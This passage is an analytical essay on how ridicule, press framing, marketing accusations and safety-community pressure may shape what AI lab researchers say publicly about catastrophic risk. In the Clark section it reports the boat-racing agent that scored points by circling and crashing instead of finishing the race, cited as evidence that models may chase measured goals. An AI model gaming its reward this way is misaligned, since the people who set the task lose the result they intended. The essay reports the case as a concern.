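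The labels can also lead listeners to ask what is wrong with the speaker. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but a few paragraphs later he says that people captured by these ideas suffer from ressentiment, which he describes as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage. Researchers would find it hard to disprove a charge of bitterness, whereas they can answer a technical objection with an experiment or a better argument.

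Andreessen's manifesto praises free inquiry, but he permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, according to the encyclopaedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Patel had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, so he lost access to a prominent guest. The penalty was small, and Patel did not work at a lab, but this is a documented case of a named person losing something after criticising accelerationism.

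People who fear AI also speculate about their opponents' minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". A lab researcher who joins this dispute can expect abuse from one camp or the other, whether they sound worried or calm.

### Jack Clark and David Sacks

The best-documented clash between a senior figure at a lab and the White House began with a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at The Curve in Berkeley in October 2025. He published the text on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, he compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious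 creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid". One reason was the behavior of an AI system at OpenAI, which he and Amodei had described in 2016. It learned to play a boat-racing video game but never finished the race, because it could score more by circling, crashing and setting itself on fire. Clark thought modern language models could likewise pursue the goal their makers measured instead of the one they meant. He added that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of knowing that it was an AI system, and that AI systems were starting to write parts of their successors' code. He conceded that AI was not yet improving itself, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

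In the speech, Clark said that even at The Curve people had said little about how they felt, although everyone was anxious, excited and worried. "We should say that," he told them. He wanted people at the labs to explain their fears far beyond such meetings, and he wanted the public to force the companies to publish more data about their systems.

Sacks replied on X on 14 October, quoting Clark's post and accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. California had recently passed the first major American AI safety bill, so the complaint about state rules concerned a real dispute. But Sacks did not address the boat, the model's apparent self-awareness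 or the code. Clark had asked mainly for disclosure, which usually costs a small company less than a licence would. A suspicious reader could still point to Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei then issued a statement on American leadership in AI, saying that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". 404 Media presented Anthropic's response as a promise to the administration that its AI was not "woke". The company clearly wanted to calm the White House, but Clark did not retract the fear he had expressed, and stressing agreement with the government on other subjects does not amount to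 understating the risk.

### Jensen Huang and the reply to Amodei's plan

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips used by AI companies and would lose sales if those companies slowed down. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by painting "a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", TechSpot reported. He argued that constant pessimism scares off investment that would make AI safer and more useful. But he also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side and, according to PC Gamer, that the pessimists had made "a lot of very sensible" points. When a host asked whether their aim was regulatory capture, he said he didn't know.

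Huang had become much harsher by September. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, called the warnings from AI leaders irresponsible and said that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he did not know what their motives were. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also reports that Huang suspected the companies of asking for new rules to escape existing laws. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts the 0% claim with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since a lab could lose control of a system without the world ending by 2030. Even so, a lab researcher who had taken the earlier advice as an invitation to speak up would have learned from the CBS remarks that Huang might question their motives.

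Later that month, Huang objected to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. He called such predictions "hurtful" and said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, points out that Hinton had himself described estimates like his as a "wild guess". Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk. But that is equally a reason to doubt an estimate of 0%, and Huang demanded scientific evidence only for the higher figure.

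In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering had spread widely through the industry and the administration. Huang told Trump in September that the president had seen through the doomsaying, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a plan for federal legislation. It included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. It would also let the government block a training run or a release. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". This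 time he argued on economic grounds that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb, while businesses that build many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly.

Supporters of the plan can answer this argument without defending Amodei's character, for example by exempting small models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. Sacks may therefore have found a real weakness in the plan, and the accusation of capture adds only the suggestion that Amodei intended it.

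### Effects on individual researchers

Sacks and Huang mostly attack companies and their leaders. A company can lose investors or face unfavourable rules, but it employs people whose job is to respond. An ordinary researcher would feel the attack differently, because a hostile post from someone with a large following can bring personal abuse. A researcher who hopes to found a start-up may also need money from investors who share Andreessen's views, although plenty of investors back people who talk about risk.

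A researcher's statement can also cost colleagues money. In September 2026, after warnings from Anthropic staff, Sacks called for a freeze on the company's stock market flotation until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Olson reports that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Employees who hold shares would have good reason to wish that a worried colleague had kept quiet, so a threat from outside the company can lead to pressure from coworkers.

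In the coverage of these disputes, no lab researcher says that accelerationist ridicule made them change an estimate or stop posting. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the closest evidence, a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. But people in meetings usually worry about what managers and colleagues think, so their silence may have nothing to do with accelerationists.

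Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and found that the mockery of 2025 had not deterred them. Most said they had come to expect dangerous AI slightly later, a concession their critics could use. However, few of them worked at frontier labs, and many were already known for their concern. They resemble Noelle-Neumann's "hard core", who keep talking when others fall silent, so their persistence is a poor guide to how a young engineer with no public reputation would react.

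Some lab staff have voiced concern publicly despite a year of attacks. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote on X in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Named Anthropic researchers went further in September and warned of human extinction. The attacks may still have deterred others, since a list of signatures leaves out anyone who agreed with the letter but feared the reaction.

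Some researchers may also have said less for reasons unrelated to ridicule. In April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them were facing personal attacks, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). A researcher who posted less that spring might have been afraid of violence or of encouraging it.

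### Sam Altman's change of tone

The clearest public shift came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, recorded what he said about AI's dangers over ten years. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us", signed the one-sentence statement on extinction and urged senators to introduce federal licensing and external audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He also wrote in an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable".

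The institute concluded that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". It has a reason to look for retreats, but the quotations are public and the change is easy to see. They don't clearly show whether his estimate of the risk changed, because someone can oppose licences at any p(doom). In November 2025, OpenAI still wrote that the risks of superintelligent systems were "potentially catastrophic".

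Accelerationists mocked talk of doom throughout this period, and the ridicule might have influenced Altman. But his company was also competing for capital, and by 2025 it had to deal with an administration that disliked AI regulation. An executive in that position would probably have softened his language even without the ridicule. Altman may also have become less worried after watching the public use his products for two years.

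Amodei faced the same government and more of the ridicule, yet he kept issuing warnings in 2025, so ridicule does not affect every leader in the same way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind regularly discussed extreme risks, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Both men worked for the same business under the same president, so their different roles and convictions must explain much of the contrast.

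Altman changed his tone again after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, agreeing with him within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. The accelerationists had not relented, and Trump rejected calls for more regulation. Ridicule was not enough to keep Altman sounding as calm as he had in 2025, whatever the reason for that earlier calm. The speed of the announcements fits the chain reaction that Kuran described, but recent hacking incidents and striking new AI capabilities had also given the executives fresh reasons to worry.

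### When an attack helps the speaker

An insult from an opponent can improve a speaker's standing with people who dislike that opponent. The day after Sacks criticised Clark, Bloomberg published Lee's (2025) column, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Readers who accepted that headline would have thought better of Anthropic because the White House had attacked it. People in AI safety could take Sacks's hostility as proof that Clark had told a powerful audience something it did not want to hear. Not all politicians on the right disapprove of alarm. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" in September 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

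In the small model of opposed audiences, a negative weight represents defiance, meaning that the researcher enjoys displeasing an audience. Suppose again that the researcher privately believes the risk is 10% and that accelerationists want to hear 0%. If the researcher gives their approval a weight of 0.2, the stated figure is 10 / 1.2, or about 8.3%. If the weight is −0.2, it is 10 / 0.8, or 12.5%. The same attack can therefore lead one person to understate the risk and another to overstate it, and an average across the two would show almost no effect.

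Researchers who speak more strongly after an attack aren't always exaggerating, though. Someone who had kept quiet for years might become angry at Sacks and publish the 10% risk estimate they had believed all along, and the attack would then have made public discussion more accurate.

Researchers could test for these effects by counting how often Anthropic employees posted about catastrophe in the months before and after Sacks's message of 14 October 2025, and comparing the change with that among similar staff at Google DeepMind, which he had not named. A relative fall at Anthropic would suggest that the attack discouraged people, and a relative rise would suggest defiance. DeepMind staff might also have taken the attack as a warning, which would make any discouraging effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would also have to check whether Anthropic had told its employees to avoid the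 subject.

To tell whether anyone misstated their beliefs, investigators would need to compare people's public risk estimates with their anonymous ones, before and after the attack. Counting posts would not show this. If someone's anonymous estimate stayed at 10% while their public one fell from 10% to 5%, ridicule would be a plausible cause. If the public estimate rose to 15% while the anonymous one stayed the same, the person was probably trying to please a friendlier audience. If both rose together, the researcher had most likely become more worried.

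## How does the press treat a lab researcher who voices alarm?

Most people read only what a reporter chose to quote from a lab researcher, under a headline the researcher did not write. Journalists have mocked researchers who voice alarm, exaggerated their words, accused them of advertising, and sometimes simply reported what they said. A researcher preparing for an interview can't know which to expect.

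### Two accounts of one resignation

In 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, resigned and posted his resignation letter on X. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called the letter one of the "wackiest letters you'll ever read". The writer mocked its four footnotes, its closing poem, its citation of a book on CosmoErotic Humanism and its "LinkedIn-brained" praise of Anthropic before turning to Sharma's reasons for leaving.

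Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, also called the letter "cryptic", but it explained Sharma's worries. He thought the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises, and his concerns ranged from bioterrorism to the "sycophancy" of the AI industry. Global News reported his plan to study poetry without joking about it and mentioned that other people had left AI companies over safety.

PC Gamer mostly mocked the letter's style. The case shows that a journalist may ridicule a worried researcher, though a short, plain warning might have avoided it. Other publications have dismissed the subject itself. *Nature* ran an editorial against doomsday talk in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article from a week later. The Post called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought that claims about it "sound closer to a religion than research".

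In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published the journalist Garrison Lovely's 20 interviews with people in AI safety. His introduction describes critics who "routinely mock" them for predicting that human-level AI is imminent. Many of those mocked would rather be known as advocates for AI safety than as doomers. Lovely takes the danger seriously, but he opened with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", and the magazine ran the piece in a series called "Hype Correction". Geoffrey Hinton thought the biggest change in recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss", such as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, now called AI dangerous. Their agreement may protect Hinton's reputation more than an unknown engineer's.

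### How Yoshua Bengio came to feel "lost"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an article headlined "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio works at a university, but his case is unusually well documented because he published an objection. He wrote that the headline was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who, like him, had built a career and identity around doing something useful for society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his research was good for the world.

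Bengio's account of the interview leaves out a sentence that other journalists quoted. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quotes him as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". The quotation starts with the same remark about the emotional challenge, so both versions probably come from the same answer. Either the published quotation is wrong or Bengio forgot the remark, and a recording would show which. Even if Pringle's version is accurate, the sentence containing "lost" does not mention his life's work.

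The headlines became more dramatic as the story spread. Reynolds's Press Association report, *'I feel lost'*, left the words "you could say" out of its headline, which turned Bengio's tentative description into a flat confession. Landymore's Futurism article, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, went further. Someone who read only these headlines could blame Bengio for exaggeration that came from editors. He is far more measured in the essay in which he objected, where he asks people on both sides to admit that they might be wrong and criticises certainty about doom as well as ridicule.

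The security expert Bruce Schneier had a similar surprise that week. He had signed the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and The New York Times ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction, and that he had taken the statement to describe a risk worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". The newspaper's reading is more convincing, because the statement contains the words "risk of extinction". Schneier's experience is more useful as a warning about signing a statement that expresses more alarm than the signer feels.

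Some coverage left little room for such misunderstandings. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) printed the whole sentence, named its best-known signatories, reported that more than 350 people had signed it, and mentioned the open letter that had called for a pause two months earlier.

### The marketing charge

Many journalists suspected that the statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was a kind of advertisement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) first reported the news and then discussed possible motives. It cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in the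 laws that politicians wrote. The article's web address includes the words "is it a marketing ploy", which suggests that an earlier headline included that question.

Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted harsher critics. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it "bluffing", but also said that most signatories meant well.

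The columnist Brian Merchant had already made the argument in March 2023, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?*. He asked why the head of a company would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. He answered that OpenAI sells power, so frightening claims about that power help to sell it. The claims attract ordinary users, who want to try a service that might "unravel the world", and corporate customers, who matter more to OpenAI's income and fear that competitors will adopt the technology first.

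Merchant cited Sam Altman's admission that he was "a little bit scared" and a paper in which OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers estimated that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. He also cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often automated because they feared missing out. Merchant argued that a company truly worried about its product would not have put it in a search engine used by huge numbers of people.

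The evidence about managers explains why a company might exaggerate how many jobs AI can do. It gives less reason to expect talk of extinction, because a manager who fears losing business to a rival does not need to believe that AI could kill everyone. Merchant's complaint about the search engine is stronger, but Altman argued that releasing the technology early would let OpenAI make mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low.

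More recent critics have concentrated on investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public in the autumn of 2026. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking valuations in the trillions need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. Marx (2026) made a similar argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. The AI critic Gary Marcus believes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams about extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accuses people who warn of doom of having made the frontier labs richer. But AI products improved greatly over the same years, so investment would probably have risen even without the warnings.

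Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. Their themes included empowering entrepreneurs and saving time, and the ones he describes encourage viewers to use AI for book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. In their advertising, then, companies seem to prefer promoting convenience to warning about extinction. Serazio might answer that the warnings impress investors, whereas commercials are for customers.

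In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "boosters", who promise an AI paradise, have much in common with doomers, who warn of catastrophe. According to Scroll.in's review, both groups have an almost religious faith in what the technology can do, and that faith dominates the debate and lets companies keep control of AI's development. A netwars review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), reports their complaint that both groups ignore harm that AI is already causing. In an earlier article for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender gave wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software as examples of such harm.

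Bender and Hanna also judge the warnings by the industry's conduct. Quoted in Eye magazine, they say that people worried about humanity's future should be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation, but that the industry is in "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that need more and more energy. This objection is fair against anyone who claims to care about every threat to humanity, but weaker against a researcher who thinks AI is much more dangerous than climate change and that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) recognises that argument but treats it as part of the problem, because it makes the danger a reason to keep building.

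The critics disagree about whether the speakers believe what they say. Baker's word "disguised" implies that they don't. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, accepts that lab researchers who warn of extinction do so in good faith. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. On his account, a researcher could state exactly what they believe and still raise the value of their employer's shares. So proof that warnings help sales would not show that researchers overstate their concern.

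### Why most technology companies stayed calm

In the December 2024 Obsolete article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Lovely tested the charge that talk of extinction helps to sell AI by comparing what technology executives had said about the risk. Lovely reasoned that if the charge were true, the companies with the most to gain should have joined in. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were then technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Among the current leaders of big technology companies, Lovely found only Elon Musk saying explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the question.

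| Executive | Company | What he said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | The idea that AI might kill everyone was "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | AI was "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) |
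| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation when asked about extinction, but did not answer the question (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Humanity could at some point lose control of the technology (2023) |

Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about AI. Mark Zuckerberg evidently thought talk of extinction was bad for business. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

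The pattern extends to smaller companies. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). If Merchant were right that fear persuades corporate customers, Gomez would have had good reason to encourage it.

Lovely also found that the leaders best known for voicing alarm had softened their language as their companies grew. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in October 2024 Dario Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly to counter his reputation as a doomer. Lovely suspects that they were under pressure from investors and lawyers and were worried about regulation. His comparison stops in 2024, before both men called for a slowdown in September 2026, when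 their companies were considering going public. The timing of that call supports the charge of marketing more than their earlier restraint did, though recent events had also given them reason to worry.

The best reply to Lovely is that alarm may help some companies and hurt others. A reader made this point in a comment on his article, suggesting that the executives' differences might reflect different market strategies. A chip maker has little to gain from telling customers that AI may kill them, but a lab that presents itself as more careful than its rivals needs people to believe that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's warnings could attract cautious customers, idealistic recruits and sympathetic politicians, even if the same warnings wouldn't help Apple.

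Lovely's comparison refutes the idea that talk of extinction helps any company that sells AI, but such talk could still help Anthropic. But people who sincerely fear AI are more likely to found a lab devoted to safety and to hire others who share their fear, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody were marketing anything. Warnings made before there was a product to sell are more informative. Altman wrote in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. One anonymous employee of a leading lab also told Lovely that the concern was usually "quite genuine" in private conversation, though that employee was defending colleagues.

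### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Critics who call extinction warnings marketing often add that the warnings distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five news items about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

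People who read about existential risk were more inclined than the control group to think AI capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect, and the estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

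These results are evidence against the claim that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But the experiments tested only one brief exposure, and only on members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open how such warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. On policy, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to current harms has in some cases grown alongside discussion of extinction.

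Extinction may also be a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This casts some doubt on Merchant's idea that apocalyptic claims attract ordinary users, though such claims could still impress investors even if they fail to mobilise voters.

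Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, not trust in the scientist who gives the warning. The closest evidence on trust comes from a survey of American adults from 2023 to 2025, reported in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). Respondents viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. People who believe that might admire a lab researcher for admitting the danger, or ask why the researcher is still building AI. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a lab employee, a former employee and a professor, and asking participants how much they trust each one.

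### Advertising or concealment

Altman has faced opposite criticisms of what he says about risk. In 2023 Merchant treated his expressions of fear as marketing. By the end of 2024 Lovely was describing his more cheerful statements as "downplaying" the danger as he came closer to power. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* criticizes the founders of AI companies for talking about catastrophe and then seeming baffled when the public believes them. Critics may also suspect less famous researchers of advertising if they sound alarmed and of hiding something if they sound calm.

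This suspicion can make public statements uninformative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks half of all lab researchers privately fear a catastrophe, that 60% of the worried ones would say so in public, and that 20% of the others would say the same for commercial reasons. After a researcher gives a warning, the reader should raise the chance that the researcher is worried from 50% to 75%. If the researcher gives no warning, the chance falls to 33%. But if the reader thinks 60% of unworried researchers would also give warnings, the chance stays at 50% whether or not the researcher gives one.

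Researchers have tried to overcome this suspicion by saying they are sincere. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. These assurances can't persuade critics like Serazio, who quoted Coxon's denial and answered that a warning can be both sincere and good for business.

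Hubinger also hedged his estimate by giving it as "more than 10%", which could mean 11% or 60%. Critics would find such a figure harder to mock than a precise one, but journalists could exaggerate it more easily.

Researchers may also say they are speaking "in a personal capacity" to separate their views from their employer's commercial interests. This has limited effect, since reporters usually want to quote them because of where they work. Hubinger introduced his estimate with "I personally think", but a week later Seymour described Hubinger's post as an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement by a senior employee of a technology giant.

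## Do safety and effective-altruist circles push researchers to sound more worried?

Many lab researchers have friends, former colleagues and possible future employers in AI safety and effective altruism. Anthropic's leaders also have ties to these circles. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once lived in a group house with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, long a leading funder of AI safety work. He is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help plan its safety strategy (Fortune, 2025).

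People also move from funders to labs. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He acknowledged a worry that the company was already absorbing too much of the field's talent. One insider estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's safety workforce, weighted by talent, is at Anthropic, though another member of the community doubted the figure. A researcher who loses standing in this community may find it harder to get a grant or a non-profit job. Lab salaries reduce that threat, so it probably matters most to researchers thinking of leaving a lab.

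Researchers may also want moral approval. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) that people there want to look good to themselves, to one another and to "the thinkers they admire". If those thinkers are frightened, a researcher who sounds relaxed may seem careless. But Vendrov worked there about three years before he wrote this, and he doesn't describe anyone exaggerating the risk to win approval.

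### Nate Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, has made the most explicit demand for people to speak up. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he argues that listeners are more likely to take the threat of extinction seriously when speakers present it as obvious and serious, and will treat the belief as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of it. Kuran and Noelle-Neumann described people who hide their views because they expect disapproval, and Soares adds that their embarrassment can produce that disapproval.

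Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cites the response to his own blunt book on the subject. He and his co-author sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise.

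This evidence suggests that some powerful people will listen to a blunt warning. It supports the claim about shame less strongly, because the book's readers did not see the same argument presented timidly. Soares admits that his evidence is partly filtered, and most of the elected officials and AI workers he approached declined to comment. An experiment could test the claim by having one speaker give the same warning confidently to some audiences and apologetically to others.

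Soares asks people to describe the danger as they see it, not to cause as much concern as possible. An employee who privately puts the risk at 2% could do what he asks by saying 2%. Soares would even call it courageous for lab employees to say, if they believe it, that nobody should race to build superintelligence but that they are doing so because they expect to do it better than the next person.

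But Soares mainly criticizes people who say less than they believe. If a community corrects understatement and ignores exaggeration, its members will sound more worried on average, even if every correction is fair. One reader thanked him for helping them stop thinking they had to understand everything about AI risk before saying they were deeply worried. That reader may have been candid for the first time, or may have become willing to speak on weaker evidence. Nothing in the comment suggests they worked at a lab.

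Leaders who sound too calm can expect open criticism. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares complained that Dario Amodei had avoided answering when Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei had elsewhere put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, so Soares had some reason to suspect understatement. But Amodei could sincerely consider 25% "not all that high", or think extinction is much less likely than other bad outcomes.

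### Approval for working at a lab

In the comments under *A case for courage*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people should go beyond candour about the technology and call lab staff evil, stigmatise them and ostracise them. He thought the community had held back because lab employees were often its members' friends, housemates or relatives. He proposed that lab employees who had suffered enough shame should be able to redeem themselves by leaving, telling the public what they had seen and joining the fight against superintelligence.

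Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that the tactic would not work on people like him. As participants argued about the meaning of evil, a comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann came up, and it made Barak less willing to talk to people who held such views. Several participants also rejected Miller's approach, and Soares, the moderator, discouraged further argument over whether lab employees are evil.

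A milder reply to Barak may be better evidence of ordinary social pressure. The commenter respected some people at the labs, but only those who treated their jobs as a "momentous responsibility" and understood that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm. A lab employee who wants this person's respect has a motive to sound grave. Barak answered that he took the risk very seriously and worked on alignment at OpenAI for that reason. He gave no estimate of the risk, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he exaggerated his concern.

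On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio made a larger demand in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He asked lab researchers to consider whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He argued that the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their aim of releasing the next model. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and acknowledged that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to try to build safe AI, which he said needed more people.

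Bengio made it harder for researchers to give a high estimate of the risk while working at a lab, though he did not ask anyone to raise their estimate. A researcher who calls the danger grave can expect to be asked why they still work there. They could resign, or argue that they reduce the danger by staying. They could also avoid the question by giving a lower number than they believe, in which case a call from the safety community would have led them to understate the risk. They might even lower their private estimate, as Bengio did when he looked away from the danger for the sake of his work.

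Carlsmith argued that his work at Anthropic could reduce the danger from AI. He wrote under his own name that AI had a double-digit probability of destroying the entire future of the human species, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to the disaster. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, but he judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading lab can set an example in testing for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation.

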